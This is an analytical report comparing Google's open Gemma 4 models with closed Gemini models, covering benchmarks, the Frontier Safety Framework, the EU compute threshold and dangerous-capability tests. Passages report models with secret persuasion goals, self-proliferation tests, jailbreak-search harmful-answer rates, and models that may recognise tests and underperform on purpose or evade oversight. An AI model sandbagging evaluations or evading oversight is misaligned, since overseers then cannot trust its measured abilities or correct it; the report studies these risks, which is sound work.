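| Test | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 20.8% | 89.2% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 42.4% | 84.3% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 29.1% | 80.0% |
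| Tau2 retail (customer service with function calls) | 6.6% | 86.4% |
| Tau2 telecom (the same for a phone company) | 3.1% | 69.3% |
| MMLU-Pro (harder version of MMLU) | 67.6% | 85.2% |
| RULER with 128,000 tokens (long texts) | 66.0% | 96.4% |

AIME is an American contest for strong high-school students, with 30 problems a year. Gemma 3 27B solved about six and Gemma 4 31B about 27. Leaked answers probably don't explain the gain, because Google's pretraining data for Gemma 4 ends in January 2025, a year before the contest. In the Tau2 tests, the model talks to a simulated customer and must use function calls to look up and change records. Gemma 3 nearly always failed the retail version, so Gemma 4's gain there is closer to a new ability than an improvement in an old one.

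Thinking mode accounts for part of the difference. Google's model card marks the Gemma 3 scores "no think", while Gemma 4's scores on all but the last of these tests come from thinking mode. The RULER scores were measured without thinking, so the improvement on long texts must have another cause. In *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes*, Raschka guesses that training data and methods account for much of the overall gain, because the basic design changed less than the scores did. But Google published no experiment that varied one factor at a time, so nobody outside the company can tell how much each factor contributed.

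The Gemma Team also disclosed less about training than it had before. It gave token counts for the first three generations but not for Gemma 4, and it did not name a teacher model. The report gives the number of chips used for the 31B model, 10,240 of Google's TPUs, but not how long they ran. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate how much computation the training took.

### Gemma 4 and the Gemini 3 models

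The Gemma Team compared Gemma 3 with several Gemini models, but the Gemma 4 report contains no Gemini scores. Google used some of the same tests for both families, so a rough comparison is still possible. The Gemini scores below come from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite* (2026) and *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), two model cards that Google published shortly before it released Gemma 4. All figures are percentages.

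| Test | Gemma 4 31B | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 84.3 | 66.7 | 82.8 | 86.9 | 94.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 19.5 | 6.9 | 11.0 | 16.0 | 44.4 |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 76.9 | 51.0 | 66.7 | 76.8 | 80.5 |
| MMMLU (multilingual exam) | 88.4 | 84.5 | 86.6 | 88.9 | 92.6 |
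| MRCR with 128,000 tokens (finding items in long texts) | 66.4 | 30.6 | 54.3 | 60.1 | 84.9 |

Small differences mean little here because Google may not have used the same settings for both families. For example, the Gemini cards specify that Humanity's Last Exam was run on the full question set, including questions with pictures, but the Gemma report does not specify which set was used.

Gemma 4 31B was about as good as Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which Google had introduced a month earlier. Each model was ahead on some tests, and Arena voters slightly preferred Gemma. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite* reports an Arena score of 1432 for Flash-Lite, and Google listed Gemma 4 31B at 1452 on the day it released the model. With a 20-point lead, Gemma should win about 53 votes in 100 against Flash-Lite.

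Flash-Lite probably answers factual questions more accurately than Gemma 4. It scored 43.3% on SimpleQA Verified, a version of the SimpleQA test of factual recall. The Gemma Team published no such score for Gemma 4, although Gemma 3's weakest result was in factual recall.

These results, like Gemma 3's Arena lead over Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, are evidence against the idea that Google keeps its open models weaker than its cheapest paid model. Gemma 4 31B beat Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 2.5 Flash on all five tests. In March 2026 Google listed 2.5 Flash-Lite at 10 cents per million input tokens, 3.1 Flash-Lite at 25 cents and 2.5 Flash at 30 cents. If Google draws the line to protect revenue, it must be protecting revenue from its more expensive models.

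Gemini 3.1 Pro was well ahead of Gemma, but its lead varied widely between tests. Gemma got nearly three times as many GPQA questions wrong and scored less than half as much on Humanity's Last Exam. On Tau2, Pro led by only 4 points in retail (90.8% to 86.4%) but by 30 in telecom (99.3% to 69.3%). A business handling simple shop orders might therefore do nearly as well with Gemma, but one with harder problems has good reason to pay for Pro.

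Judging by two benchmarks, Google's best open model in April 2026, Gemma 4 31B, was a little over nine months behind its closed models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google was already selling when it released Gemma 3n in June 2025, scored 86.4% on GPQA Diamond and 21.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, according to the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025). Gemma 4 31B scored about two points lower on each.

### The wider gap after Gemini 4

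Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, its current top model, on 30 September 2026 and made it generally available on 13 October (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). The testing company Artificial Analysis gives the new model 53 points on an ability index that combines ten evaluations, compared with 30 for Gemini 3.1 Pro (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). Since Gemma 4 31B trailed 3.1 Pro on every test they share, the gap between Google's best open and closed models is now much wider than it was in April.

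Argon can also output up to a million tokens at once, up from 64,000 in earlier models, according to The News International's *Google launches Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model* (2026). Output includes the model's reasoning, so the higher limit gives it room to work on longer tasks.

The cheap closed models have improved as well. In July, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* reported a score of 54.2% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of fixing problems in real software projects. That was up from 38.3% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and equal to Gemini 3.1 Pro's score in February. By summer, Google had released a better cheap model than the paid one Gemma 4 had matched in spring.

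Google has not released a general-purpose Gemma since Gemma 4. With Gemini 2.5 Pro again as the point of comparison, Google's best open model was about a year and a half behind by December 2026. Much of that lag comes from the timing of releases, and a Gemma 5 could shorten it immediately.

### Much larger open models

The Gemma Team compares Gemma 4 with open models many times its size. These are some of the Arena scores it lists from 19 June 2026.

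| Open model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Arena score | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.1 | 744B | 40B | 1475 | ± 6 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 1,000B | 42B | 1466 | ± 5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1,000B | 32B | 1460 | ± 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Thinking | 1,600B | 49B | 1458 | ± 5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31B | 31B | 1451 | ± 8 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B-A17B | 397B | 17B | 1444 | ± 4 |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 26B | 4B | 1438 | ± 8 |
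| Gemma 3 27B | 27B | 27B | 1366 | ± 4 |

GLM 5.1 has 24 times as many parameters as Gemma 4 31B but should win only about 53 of every 100 votes when people compare the two in ordinary conversation. At two bytes per parameter, GLM's weights need at least 19 accelerators with 80 gigabytes of memory each, while Gemma's fit on one.

It helps more on hard questions. CodeSOTA's *reasoning benchmarks*, a collection of published scores, lists Kimi K2.6 at 90.5% on GPQA Diamond and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 90.1%, about six points above Gemma 4 31B. Both scores were close to the 91.9% Gemini 3 Pro scored in November 2025. On that test, the best open models of April 2026 were roughly five months behind Google's closed ones, about half of Gemma's lag. The estimate is crude because it is hard to tell models apart when they score above 90%.

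Gemma 4 31B performs about as well as its closest rival in size. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis measured it at 85.7% on GPQA Diamond, slightly higher than Google's own figure. Among open models with fewer than 40 billion parameters, only Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B scored higher, at 85.8%. Raschka found that the two also scored about the same on MMLU-Pro and LiveCodeBench. This suggests that Google restricted Gemma 4's size but made the model about as good as it could at 31 billion parameters. If Google had deliberately weakened it to protect Gemini, a rival of about the same size should have clearly beaten it.

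### What Google had not opened by December 2026

*Google DeepMind Releases CellGemma, an Open Model for Cell Drug Response* (Razzaq, 2026) describes the newest Gemma release, a specialised version of Gemma 4 that predicts how cells react to drugs. The model adds a scientific use to the open family but none of the general abilities in this table.

| Still closed | Example | Closest Gemma 4 equivalent |
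|---|---|---|
| Large general models | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 4 Argon | 31B |
| Million-token context | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 256K |
| Long recordings | Gemini 1.5 Pro (an hour of video in 2024) | 30 seconds of audio, 60 seconds of video |
| Image generation | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image | None |
| Video generation | Veo | None |
| Speech generation | Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS | None |
| Strongest reasoning mode | Deep Think | Ordinary thinking mode |

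Memory is no longer a good reason to leave out the million-token window. By the Gemma Team's figures, a 32,000-token context takes 0.28 gigabytes in the 26B model. A million tokens would need at most 32 times as much, or about 9 gigabytes, which would fit on an 80-gigabyte accelerator alongside the model's 52 gigabytes of weights. The 31B model would need up to 35 gigabytes for the same context, so it would fit only with quantized weights.

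Google probably kept the million-token context window out of Gemma 4 because training on long texts is expensive and it wanted to keep a selling point for Gemini. Poor quality is a less likely reason. Between 128,000 and a million tokens, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on the MRCR test falls from 84.9% to 26.3% and Flash-Lite's falls from 60.1% to 12.3%, but Google still sells Flash-Lite with the million-token window. Withholding long context out of caution would make little sense, since DeepSeek designed its open V4 models for contexts of a million tokens.

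The limit on video is also much tighter than the context window requires. Google's model card allows 60 seconds at one frame per second. At the lowest level of detail, 70 tokens per frame, a 60-second clip takes 4,200 tokens. An hour would take 252,000, which just fits in the larger models' window. Google may not have trained Gemma on clips longer than a minute.

Size is unlikely to be the only obstacle to an open image generator. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (2026) describes a closed image generator based on the cheapest line of Gemini models, and its *Model cards* lists several more closed models for images and speech. Misuse is a more plausible concern for image generation than it was for image input. People can use a generator to make sexual or deceptive pictures of real people, and Google could not filter their requests if the model were open. But other companies have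 released open image generators for years, and Google earns money from its closed ones, so commercial interests could explain the decision just as well.

Deep Think, a mode Google offers with its strongest Gemini models, uses much more computation on each answer. Withholding it restricts users of open models less than withholding a large model does. Anyone with the Gemma 4 weights can run the model many times on one problem and pick the best answer, if they are willing to pay for the computation. They have no comparable way to give Gemma 4 the knowledge of a model many times its size.

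## Google's danger thresholds and the EU's compute threshold

Google published the first version of the Frontier Safety Framework, its policy on severe risks, in May 2024 and has revised it three times since. If danger explains why Gemini is closed, the closed models should have reached the framework's thresholds or come close to them. The European Union also has a threshold for large models, but it is based on the computation used in training rather than on what a model can do.

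### Critical Capability Levels

Google builds its framework around Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). The current version, *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) of 17 April, defines a CCL as a level of ability at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Google sets each CCL by identifying the main ways a model could cause such harm and the minimum abilities it would need to do so. CBRN in the table stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

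| Domain | What a model at the CCL does | Recommended security level |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Cyber | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation (exploratory) | Systematically changes people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, with the same result | 2+ |
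| AI research, acceleration | Has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | 3 |
| AI research, automation | Can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | 4 |

Google has changed the domains since 2024. The first *Frontier Safety Framework* (May 2024) covered biological weapons but not chemical or nuclear ones. It also had a CCL for autonomy, which a model would reach if it could acquire resources and use them to run copies of itself on rented hardware. The second version (February 2025) removed the autonomy domain, widened biological weapons to CBRN and added levels for models that might undermine human control. The third version (September 2025) added manipulation.

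Google also changed what counts as reaching a CCL. In February 2025, there were two cyber levels. A model reached one if it cut the cost of high-impact attacks to a tenth or less of their cost with 2024 AI tools, and the other if it drastically cut the cost of attacks on poorly defended organisations. Since September 2025, there has been a single cyber level, which depends on expected harm. Google DeepMind (2025) presented the new definitions as sharper, because they single out the threats that need the strictest treatment. They are also harder for outsiders to check. An experiment can measure how much time or money a model saves an attacker, but expected harm also depends on how many attackers there are and how well their targets defend themselves.

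Google tests its models only from time to time, so it sets an alert threshold a little below each CCL. A model that reaches the alert threshold is close enough that it, or an updated version, might reach the CCL before the next full assessment. In 2024, Google aimed to test after every three months of fine-tuning and every sixfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines a model's size, its training data and improvements in method. Google estimated that a sixfold increase corresponds to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large. Later versions of the framework give no fixed interval. Google now assesses each new frontier model before its first release, and assesses updates to that model only if they are materially more capable.

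When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the Critical Capability Level (CCL) and draws up a response plan, which usually includes extra safeguards. In April 2026, Google also introduced Tracked Capability Levels for risks of significant but not severe harm. One covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. Another covers models that understand their own situation and evade oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out a serious loss of human control.

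### Security levels and the clause on open release

The security levels in the table follow a scale from RAND, an American research institute, for protecting model weights against theft. Level 2 includes controls on who can use the weights, secure storage and detection of suspicious activity. Google's "2+" adds protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups, for example through background checks and round-the-clock monitoring. At level 3, no one should be able to access the weights on their own, and level 4 isolates the weights further.

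Google recommends protection no higher than level 2+ for a model that is good at hacking, even though it accepts that well-resourced states might want such a model. It expects AI to help defenders too, and judges that a higher level would hold back innovation too much. The levels are recommendations to the whole industry, and Google writes that they will be of limited use unless every frontier developer applies them.

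Google protects weights because anyone who has them can remove a model's safeguards, as Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) points out. Someone who downloads a published model can do whatever a thief could do with a stolen one.

The May 2024 version has no exception for open models. In February 2025, Google added that it might adjust a recommended security level if "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks". That September, it also added these words to its criteria for accepting the risk of a model that has reached a CCL. The current version has them in both places. So Google has explicitly left itself a way to publish a model that would otherwise need protection from theft.

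The exception covers only the security of the weights. For a model that reaches a CCL for misuse, Google must also judge that its safeguards have reduced the risk of harm to an acceptable level before releasing the model outside the company. In September 2025, Google listed these criteria after the words "for example", which allowed for others. Google removed those words in April 2026, so a model now has to meet both requirements.

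An open model would have trouble meeting the requirement for safeguards. The measures Google lists include safety training, monitoring, action against accounts, identity checks and fixes for "jailbreaks" (prompts that get a model to ignore its rules). Most of these work only on a service that Google runs, and users can undo the safety training by fine-tuning the model. Google also considers how widely a model is released, and publishing the weights is about as wide as a release can be.

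Google's policy could still allow it to publish an open model that has reached a CCL if a rival's public model has the same dangerous ability and weaker safeguards. Google reasons that releasing its own model would then add little risk.

None of the framework's four versions mentions Gemma or requires Google to publish a model that is safe enough. It is unclear whether the framework applies to Gemma. The current version defines a frontier model as one whose general abilities come close to or exceed those of Google's other models. Gemma 4 31B was well behind Gemini 3.1 Pro when Google released it. But Google writes that it may check models behind the frontier to see whether they need a full assessment.

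### The Gemini models that reached a threshold

Google reported in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks and that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the one for CBRN. Gemini 3 Pro, released that November, also reached the cyber alert threshold, so Google tested its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, further on cyber tasks. In February 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold but not the CCL, according to *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary by ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' policy documents. The summary also reports that safeguards for both cyber and CBRN risks stayed active.

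For Gemini 4 Argon, Google reported in October 2026 that it had found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of its AI research. This implies that Argon has not reached either CCL for AI research. Google tested Argon's safeguards against cyber and CBRN misuse, probably because it considers those the most pressing risks.

Google also has a trusted-access scheme for Argon called the Fairwind Program. Such schemes usually give vetted customers abilities that are blocked for everyone else. A security company, for example, might get help finding software flaws when an anonymous user would not. Google could not make that distinction with a model that anyone can download, so its safeguards for Argon depend on keeping the weights private, whatever level Argon has reached in these domains.

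### What the thresholds can explain

If a Gemini model reached the cyber CCL, Google would try to keep criminal groups from stealing its weights. Publishing the weights would let those groups download them, so Google could consistently do both only if theft would do little additional harm. That might be true if other companies had already published equally capable models, which is the kind of case Google's exceptions allow for. Otherwise, reaching a CCL is a good reason not to publish a model's weights.

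The framework has no corresponding rule in favour of opening models below the thresholds. If a model reaches no CCL or Tracked Capability Level, Google considers its risk acceptable for "further development and deployment". Deployment covers both use inside Google and release outside it, so Google may publish the model, sell access to it or do neither. The policy therefore cannot explain why Google kept a particular model below the thresholds closed.

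Danger does not easily explain why Google keeps several Gemini models closed. Gemini Nano is weaker than the largest Gemma models, and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite did worse than Gemma 3 27B in the Arena. A clearer case is Gemini 2.0 Flash, which Google shut down in June 2026, two months after publishing Gemma 4 31B. That Gemma model outscored even 2.0 Flash's successor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on all five of the tests compared earlier. Those tests don't measure dangerous abilities directly, but it would be surprising if an older model that is worse at science and expert questions gave more help to an attacker. Google could have published the 2.0 Flash weights when it stopped selling the model, but it did not.

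Danger is a much better explanation for why Google keeps its strongest models closed. A model that has reached an alert threshold may still be below the CCL, but Google regards it as close enough to need a response plan. Since 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro, 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro have each reached an alert threshold. Danger does not explain why Google kept their predecessors closed in 2023 and 2024. In May 2024, Google said the severe risks covered by its framework were still in the future, and it expected to put the framework into practice "well before" they appeared.

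Google may hold open models to a stricter standard than its written one, because it cannot undo their release. Its framework allows this, since Google says other considerations may lead to stronger measures than those it specifies. A stricter standard would make sense. With a closed model, the gap between the alert threshold and the CCL only has to last until Google's next assessment. With an open model, the gap would have to cover every improvement users might make for as long as anyone runs it. A model below every CCL could therefore be safe to sell access to but unsafe to release openly.

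This could justify keeping a model like Gemini 3.1 Pro closed, and perhaps some much weaker models. But a standard based on ability should treat equally capable models alike, however strict it is. Gemma 4 31B met whatever standard Google applied in April 2026, so an older Gemini model should meet it too, unless it has a dangerous skill that Gemma lacks.

A cautious company might also sell a model for a few years, watch for misuse and publish the weights if it found none. Gemini 1.0 Pro is now three years old, and Google has not published its weights. Preparing an old model for open release would take some work, but that is a practical obstacle, not a safety concern. An unwritten standard is also difficult to test, because one can always adjust it to fit what Google did. The idea that Google follows such a standard would be more convincing if Google stated it, or had held back a Gemma model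 after a worrying test result.

### The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations

The EU's AI Act uses training computation as a rough measure of a model's danger. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the additions and multiplications a computer performs. A developer can argue that a model above the threshold does not pose such a risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below it as posing one.

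Developers of open-source models below the threshold are exempt from some of the Act's duties. They do not have to write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model, and those from outside the EU do not have to appoint a representative there. These exemptions end if a model poses systemic risk, and its developer must then also evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. The Act does not forbid publishing the weights of such a model, but some of these duties are easier to meet with a closed model. For example, Google can investigate an incident on its own servers much more easily than one involving a downloaded copy.

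Multiplying a model's parameter count by its number of training tokens, then by six, gives a rough estimate of the operations used to train each Gemma model whose token count Google has published.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 7B | 8.5B | 6 trillion | 3.1 × 10^23 | 3% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 27.2B | 13 trillion | 2.1 × 10^24 | 21% |
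| Gemma 3 27B | 27B | 14 trillion | 2.3 × 10^24 | 23% |

Google has not published a token count for Gemma 4. A dense 31B model would reach the threshold of 10^25 operations at about 54 trillion tokens, nearly four times as many as Gemma 3 27B used. As another rough check, if each of the 10,240 chips that trained the 31B model performed 200 trillion useful operations per second, a plausible rate for a recent Google chip, the run would pass the threshold after about 57 days. Gemma 4 31B is probably still below the threshold, but it could be much closer than Gemma 3 was. The 26B mixture-of-experts model uses only 3.8 billion parameters per token, so it would need about 440 trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

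These estimates leave out the computation used by larger models that helped with training. A recital to the Act, one of the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, counts computation for any activity meant to improve a model before release toward the training total, and gives synthetic data generation as an example. If Google ran Gemini 3 to write training text for Gemma 4, that computation should count. The recital doesn't list distillation as an example, but running a teacher model to produce predictions has the same purpose, so it would plausibly count too.

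At two operations per parameter for each token, a teacher that used 276 billion parameters at each step would add 7.7 × 10^24 operations over Gemma 3 27B's 14 trillion training tokens, enough to bring the total to the 10^25 threshold. A teacher of that size is quite possible, since the reward model for Gemma 2 27B apparently had around 270 billion parameters. If the teacher's operations are counted, Gemma 3 27B may have been near the threshold or even above it.

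If the teacher's own training also counted, a small student would exceed the threshold whenever its teacher did, even if teaching the student took little computation. That reading of the recital seems less natural if Google built the teacher mainly for other purposes, such as selling it as Gemini.

There is no public evidence that Google chose Gemma's sizes to avoid the EU's threshold. Google has explained the sizes in terms of hardware. The timing is inconclusive, because EU negotiators agreed on 10^25 in December 2023, two months before Google released Gemma 1. But if Google was limiting Gemma's size to stay under the threshold, the largest models should be just below it, and by the usual estimate the first three generations were far below it.

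The threshold would also allow much larger open models. With 14 trillion training tokens, Google could train a dense model of about 119 billion parameters before reaching it. A mixture-of-experts model could be larger still, because only its active parameters count. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses 49 billion for each token, so a model with the same parameter counts could train on about 34 trillion tokens and stay under the limit. Counting a teacher model's compute would lower these figures, but Google could use a smaller teacher or none.

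The exemptions probably gave Google little incentive to keep the first three generations of Gemma below the EU's compute threshold. They apply only to models with a free and open-source licence, and Google's terms for Gemma 1 to Gemma 3 restricted how people could use the models. Gemma 4 has a standard open-source licence, so Google would now lose exemptions by crossing the threshold, though it already has to meet the systemic-risk duties for its largest Gemini models.

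The Act also gives Google no reason to keep small Gemini models closed. Below the threshold, only open-source models get the exemptions, so publishing a model like Gemini Nano under an open-source licence would slightly reduce Google's legal duties.

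## Tests of Gemma and Gemini for dangerous capabilities

If a company decides which models to release openly based on how dangerous they are, it needs to know what each one could help an attacker do. Google published its fullest comparison of dangerous capabilities in 2024, when it tested Gemma 2 27B alongside closed Gemini models. It has published much less about later Gemma generations, which are far more capable.

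### Gemma 2 and Gemini in 2024

The Gemma Team tested Gemma 2 for hacking, persuasion, self-proliferation, and knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Self-proliferation means setting up AI agents on other machines and obtaining the resources to keep them running.

The hacking tests were capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a simulated server and retrieve secret information. Of the three sets Google used, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) rates InterCode-CTF as undergraduate level, Google's internal set as graduate level and challenges from the training site Hack The Box as professional level. For security reasons, Google left out the InterCode challenges that require internet access, so its scores are not comparable with other developers' scores.

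The team tested for self-proliferation with ten tasks, such as setting up an open language model on a cloud server. It divided the tasks into 45 milestones so that partial progress would count. The table gives the results from *Gemma 2*.

| Model | Weights | InterCode-CTF (of 76) | Internal set (of 13) | Hack The Box (of 13) | Self-proliferation milestones (of 45) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Closed | 62 | 4 | 0 | 25 |
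| Gemma 2 27B | Open | 34 | 1 | 0 | 22 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Closed | 28 | 3 | 0 | 16 |

Gemma 2 27B scored higher than Gemini 1.0 Ultra, the closed flagship Google had announced about six months earlier, on InterCode-CTF and the milestones, but solved two fewer challenges on the internal set. These differences are small for such short tests. Two equally good models would differ by six or more challenges out of 76 about a third of the time, so it is safer to say that Gemma was roughly level with Ultra. Gemini 1.5 Pro's lead of 28 challenges over Gemma on InterCode-CTF is much too large to be due to chance.

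None of the three models completed any self-proliferation task from start to finish. Gemma failed even the easiest one, installing a Bitcoin wallet. The team also estimated how much information an expert would have to supply for each model to complete all ten tasks. Gemma needed 12,462 bits, about 4% less than Ultra and 13% more than 1.5 Pro.

The persuasion tests used human participants. In one, they chatted with the model as if catching up with an old friend, and 80% reported a personal connection with Gemma, compared with 82% for 1.5 Pro and 69% for Ultra. In another, the model had a secret goal, such as getting the participant to click a suspicious link. Gemma succeeded with 34% of participants, 1.5 Pro with 36% and Ultra with 18%. When the goal was to get participants to give part of a £20 bonus to charity, no model did significantly better than having no chatbot.

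On this evidence, Ultra was no more dangerous than Gemma 2 27B at hacking or self-proliferation, and neither was close to being able to carry out a serious attack alone. Ultra may have known more about weapons, since it did better on general knowledge exams. The team reports only that Gemma's CBRN knowledge was low, and gives no CBRN scores for either model. Unless Ultra's weapons knowledge was a concern, danger is a poor explanation for Google keeping it closed after June 2024.

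### Gemma 3 and assurance from a stronger model

Google tested Gemma 3 less thoroughly in March 2025. Google checked how often the models broke its content rules. It also ran multiple-choice tests of CBRN knowledge because the models had improved at science and mathematics. It again described that knowledge as low without giving scores. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* contains no results for hacking, self-proliferation or persuasion.

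The Gemma Team justified the smaller set of tests with the rule of thumb that thoroughly evaluating a more capable model "often provides sufficient assurance for less capable ones". If a strong Gemini model cannot carry out a cyberattack, a weaker Gemma model presumably can't either. The rule saves a lot of work, especially on tests that need human participants. It is hard to object to when the gap in capability is very wide, such as when a 1B model is not tested for hacking because a much larger model from the same family has failed.

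The rule depends on three assumptions. The open model must be weaker in every dangerous domain, not just on average. Google's testers must have gotten as much capability out of the stronger model as users will ever get out of the open one. And retraining must not make the open model more capable than the stronger one.

Google's 2024 results suggest that models may not rank in the same order in every domain. Gemma 2 27B trailed Gemini 1.0 Ultra on general benchmarks but matched it at hacking. Even within the Gemini family, the order changed from task to task. Gemini 1.0 Pro, the weaker model, persuaded 43% of participants to click a link, against Ultra's 18%, but did worse than Ultra at getting them to run suspicious code or look up a researcher's email address.

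The assumption is safer when the gap between the models is wider. Gemini 1.5 Pro did at least as well as Gemma 2 27B on every measure in the table above. Gemini 2.0 Pro beat Gemma 3 27B on all ten of the general benchmarks compared earlier, so it would have been a reasonable model to rely on. But Google did not name the stronger model whose tests it relied on, so outsiders could not check the results. Google also did not always publish safety results promptly. Fortune (2025) reported that Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report two weeks after Gemma 3, which critics called a breach of its public commitments.

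The assumption about testing effort is harder to defend. Under the version of the Frontier Safety Framework then in force, Google aimed to test models with "appropriate scaffolding", meaning software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. But Google could use only the scaffolding available at the time, while people who download an open model can keep trying for years, with tools that didn't exist when Google tested the stronger model.

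A very capable model might also recognise a test and do badly on purpose, in which case its low score would be poor evidence of what a weaker model can do. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon includes a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance.

### OpenAI's test of a retrained open model

OpenAI tested the effect of harmful retraining before it released its open model gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the test in *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*. They fine-tuned gpt-oss as a well-equipped attacker might, to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and then measured the result. They used reinforcement learning with web browsing for biology and trained the model on capture-the-flag challenges for hacking.

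The retrained model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which its safety policy calls for stronger safeguards. In this case, the result fits the assumption behind Google's rule that a weaker open model will not overtake a stronger closed one, even after deliberate retraining.

But OpenAI learned this only by running the experiment. The result covers two domains, and another team with better methods or more computation might have got further. The result also can't be applied to Gemma 4 on the assumption that gpt-oss is more capable, because a chart on Google's product page gives Gemma 4 31B an Arena score of 1451 and gpt-oss-120b 1354. None of the reports on Gemma 2, 3 and 4 describes a test of this kind.

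Testing an open model after fine-tuning is more useful than testing it as released, because a score for the released model only measures what an attacker can do before any fine-tuning. Google could fine-tune and test a Gemma model this way before release, and hold it back if the result crossed a threshold.

### A stronger model near a threshold

A stronger model's test results can show that a weaker model is safe only if the stronger model is itself clearly safe. Suppose hacking ability were scored from 0 to 100, with Google's alert threshold at 70 and the Critical Capability Level at 80. If Gemini scored 40, any weaker model would be well below both. If Gemini scored 75, a weaker model might score 30 or 74, and Google would have to test the weaker model to find out.

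When Google released Gemma 4, Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical capability level (CCL), according to ConductAtlas. If Gemma 4 was weaker at hacking than Gemini 3.1 Pro, it was also below the CCL, but it could still have been above the alert threshold.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model that scored only slightly higher than Gemma 4 31B on general benchmarks, had also reached the cyber alert threshold. Google therefore could not infer from 2.5 Pro's results that Gemma 4 was safely below the threshold. The similar scores don't show that Gemma 4 reached it, since the benchmarks cover science and expert questions rather than hacking.

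Gemma 4 was also much better than Gemma 3 at some skills used in hacking. On Terminal Bench Hard, which tests whether a model can complete tasks by typing commands into a computer, Gemma 3 27B scored 4% and Gemma 4 31B scored 36%. On problems from the competitive programming site Codeforces, the older model was rated 110 and the newer one 2150. These scores are a good reason to run a hacking test, but they can't replace one, because many programmers with these skills cannot break into a server.

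In the 2024 tests, Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 82% of the InterCode-CTF challenges, which left little room to measure stronger models. By 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute, Google had added eight challenges that measure reconnaissance, the development and use of hacking tools, and operational security (the ability to avoid detection).

### The missing scores for Gemma 4

In the *Gemma 4 Technical Report*, the Gemma Team writes that Gemma 4 "undergoes the same rigorous safety evaluations as Gemini models" and that its testing upholds the commitments in the Frontier Safety Framework. The report does not repeat the rule about stronger models, and it publishes no scores for hacking, CBRN knowledge, persuasion or self-proliferation.

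The results it does describe concern content safety, such as how often the models produce hate speech, sexual material or instructions for dangerous activities. It reports "minimal policy violations" and large improvements over Gemma 3, but gives no figures. Google DeepMind's model card covers the same topics. Google's product page mentions only infrastructure security, which is about how Google protects its systems, not what the model can do.

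Google publishes far more about its closed flagships than about Gemma. Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page links to a separate safety report for Gemini 3 Pro but to none for a Gemma model. The *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* focuses its analysis of cyber risk on how far the model could cut the cost of high-impact attacks. The Argon report has more than 30 pages on misuse risks and includes sections on independent outside testing for CBRN, cyber and manipulation.

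Google may have run the same dangerous-capability tests on Gemma 4 and kept the results private, or it may have used "the same rigorous safety evaluations" to mean only the content tests. The second seems more likely, because both the report and the model card then describe only content rules. Either way, outsiders cannot tell how close Gemma 4 came to any threshold, or whether a test result influenced Google's decision to stop at 31 billion parameters.

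Outside evaluations fill little of this gap. A week after the release, Vals AI's *Gemma 4 31B IT* (2026) reported results on general benchmarks, and the model ranked 60th of 98 on one of them.

*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) is more relevant, but it measures how willing models are to give harmful answers rather than their ability to cause harm. The researchers used an automated search to develop prompts that might get past a model's safety training, and counted how often the model gave a harmful answer instead of refusing.

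| Model | Harmful answers | Variation between runs (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 7B | 21.3% | 3.7 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.0% | 10.6 points |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.7% | 1.3 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | 12.3% | 4.2 points |

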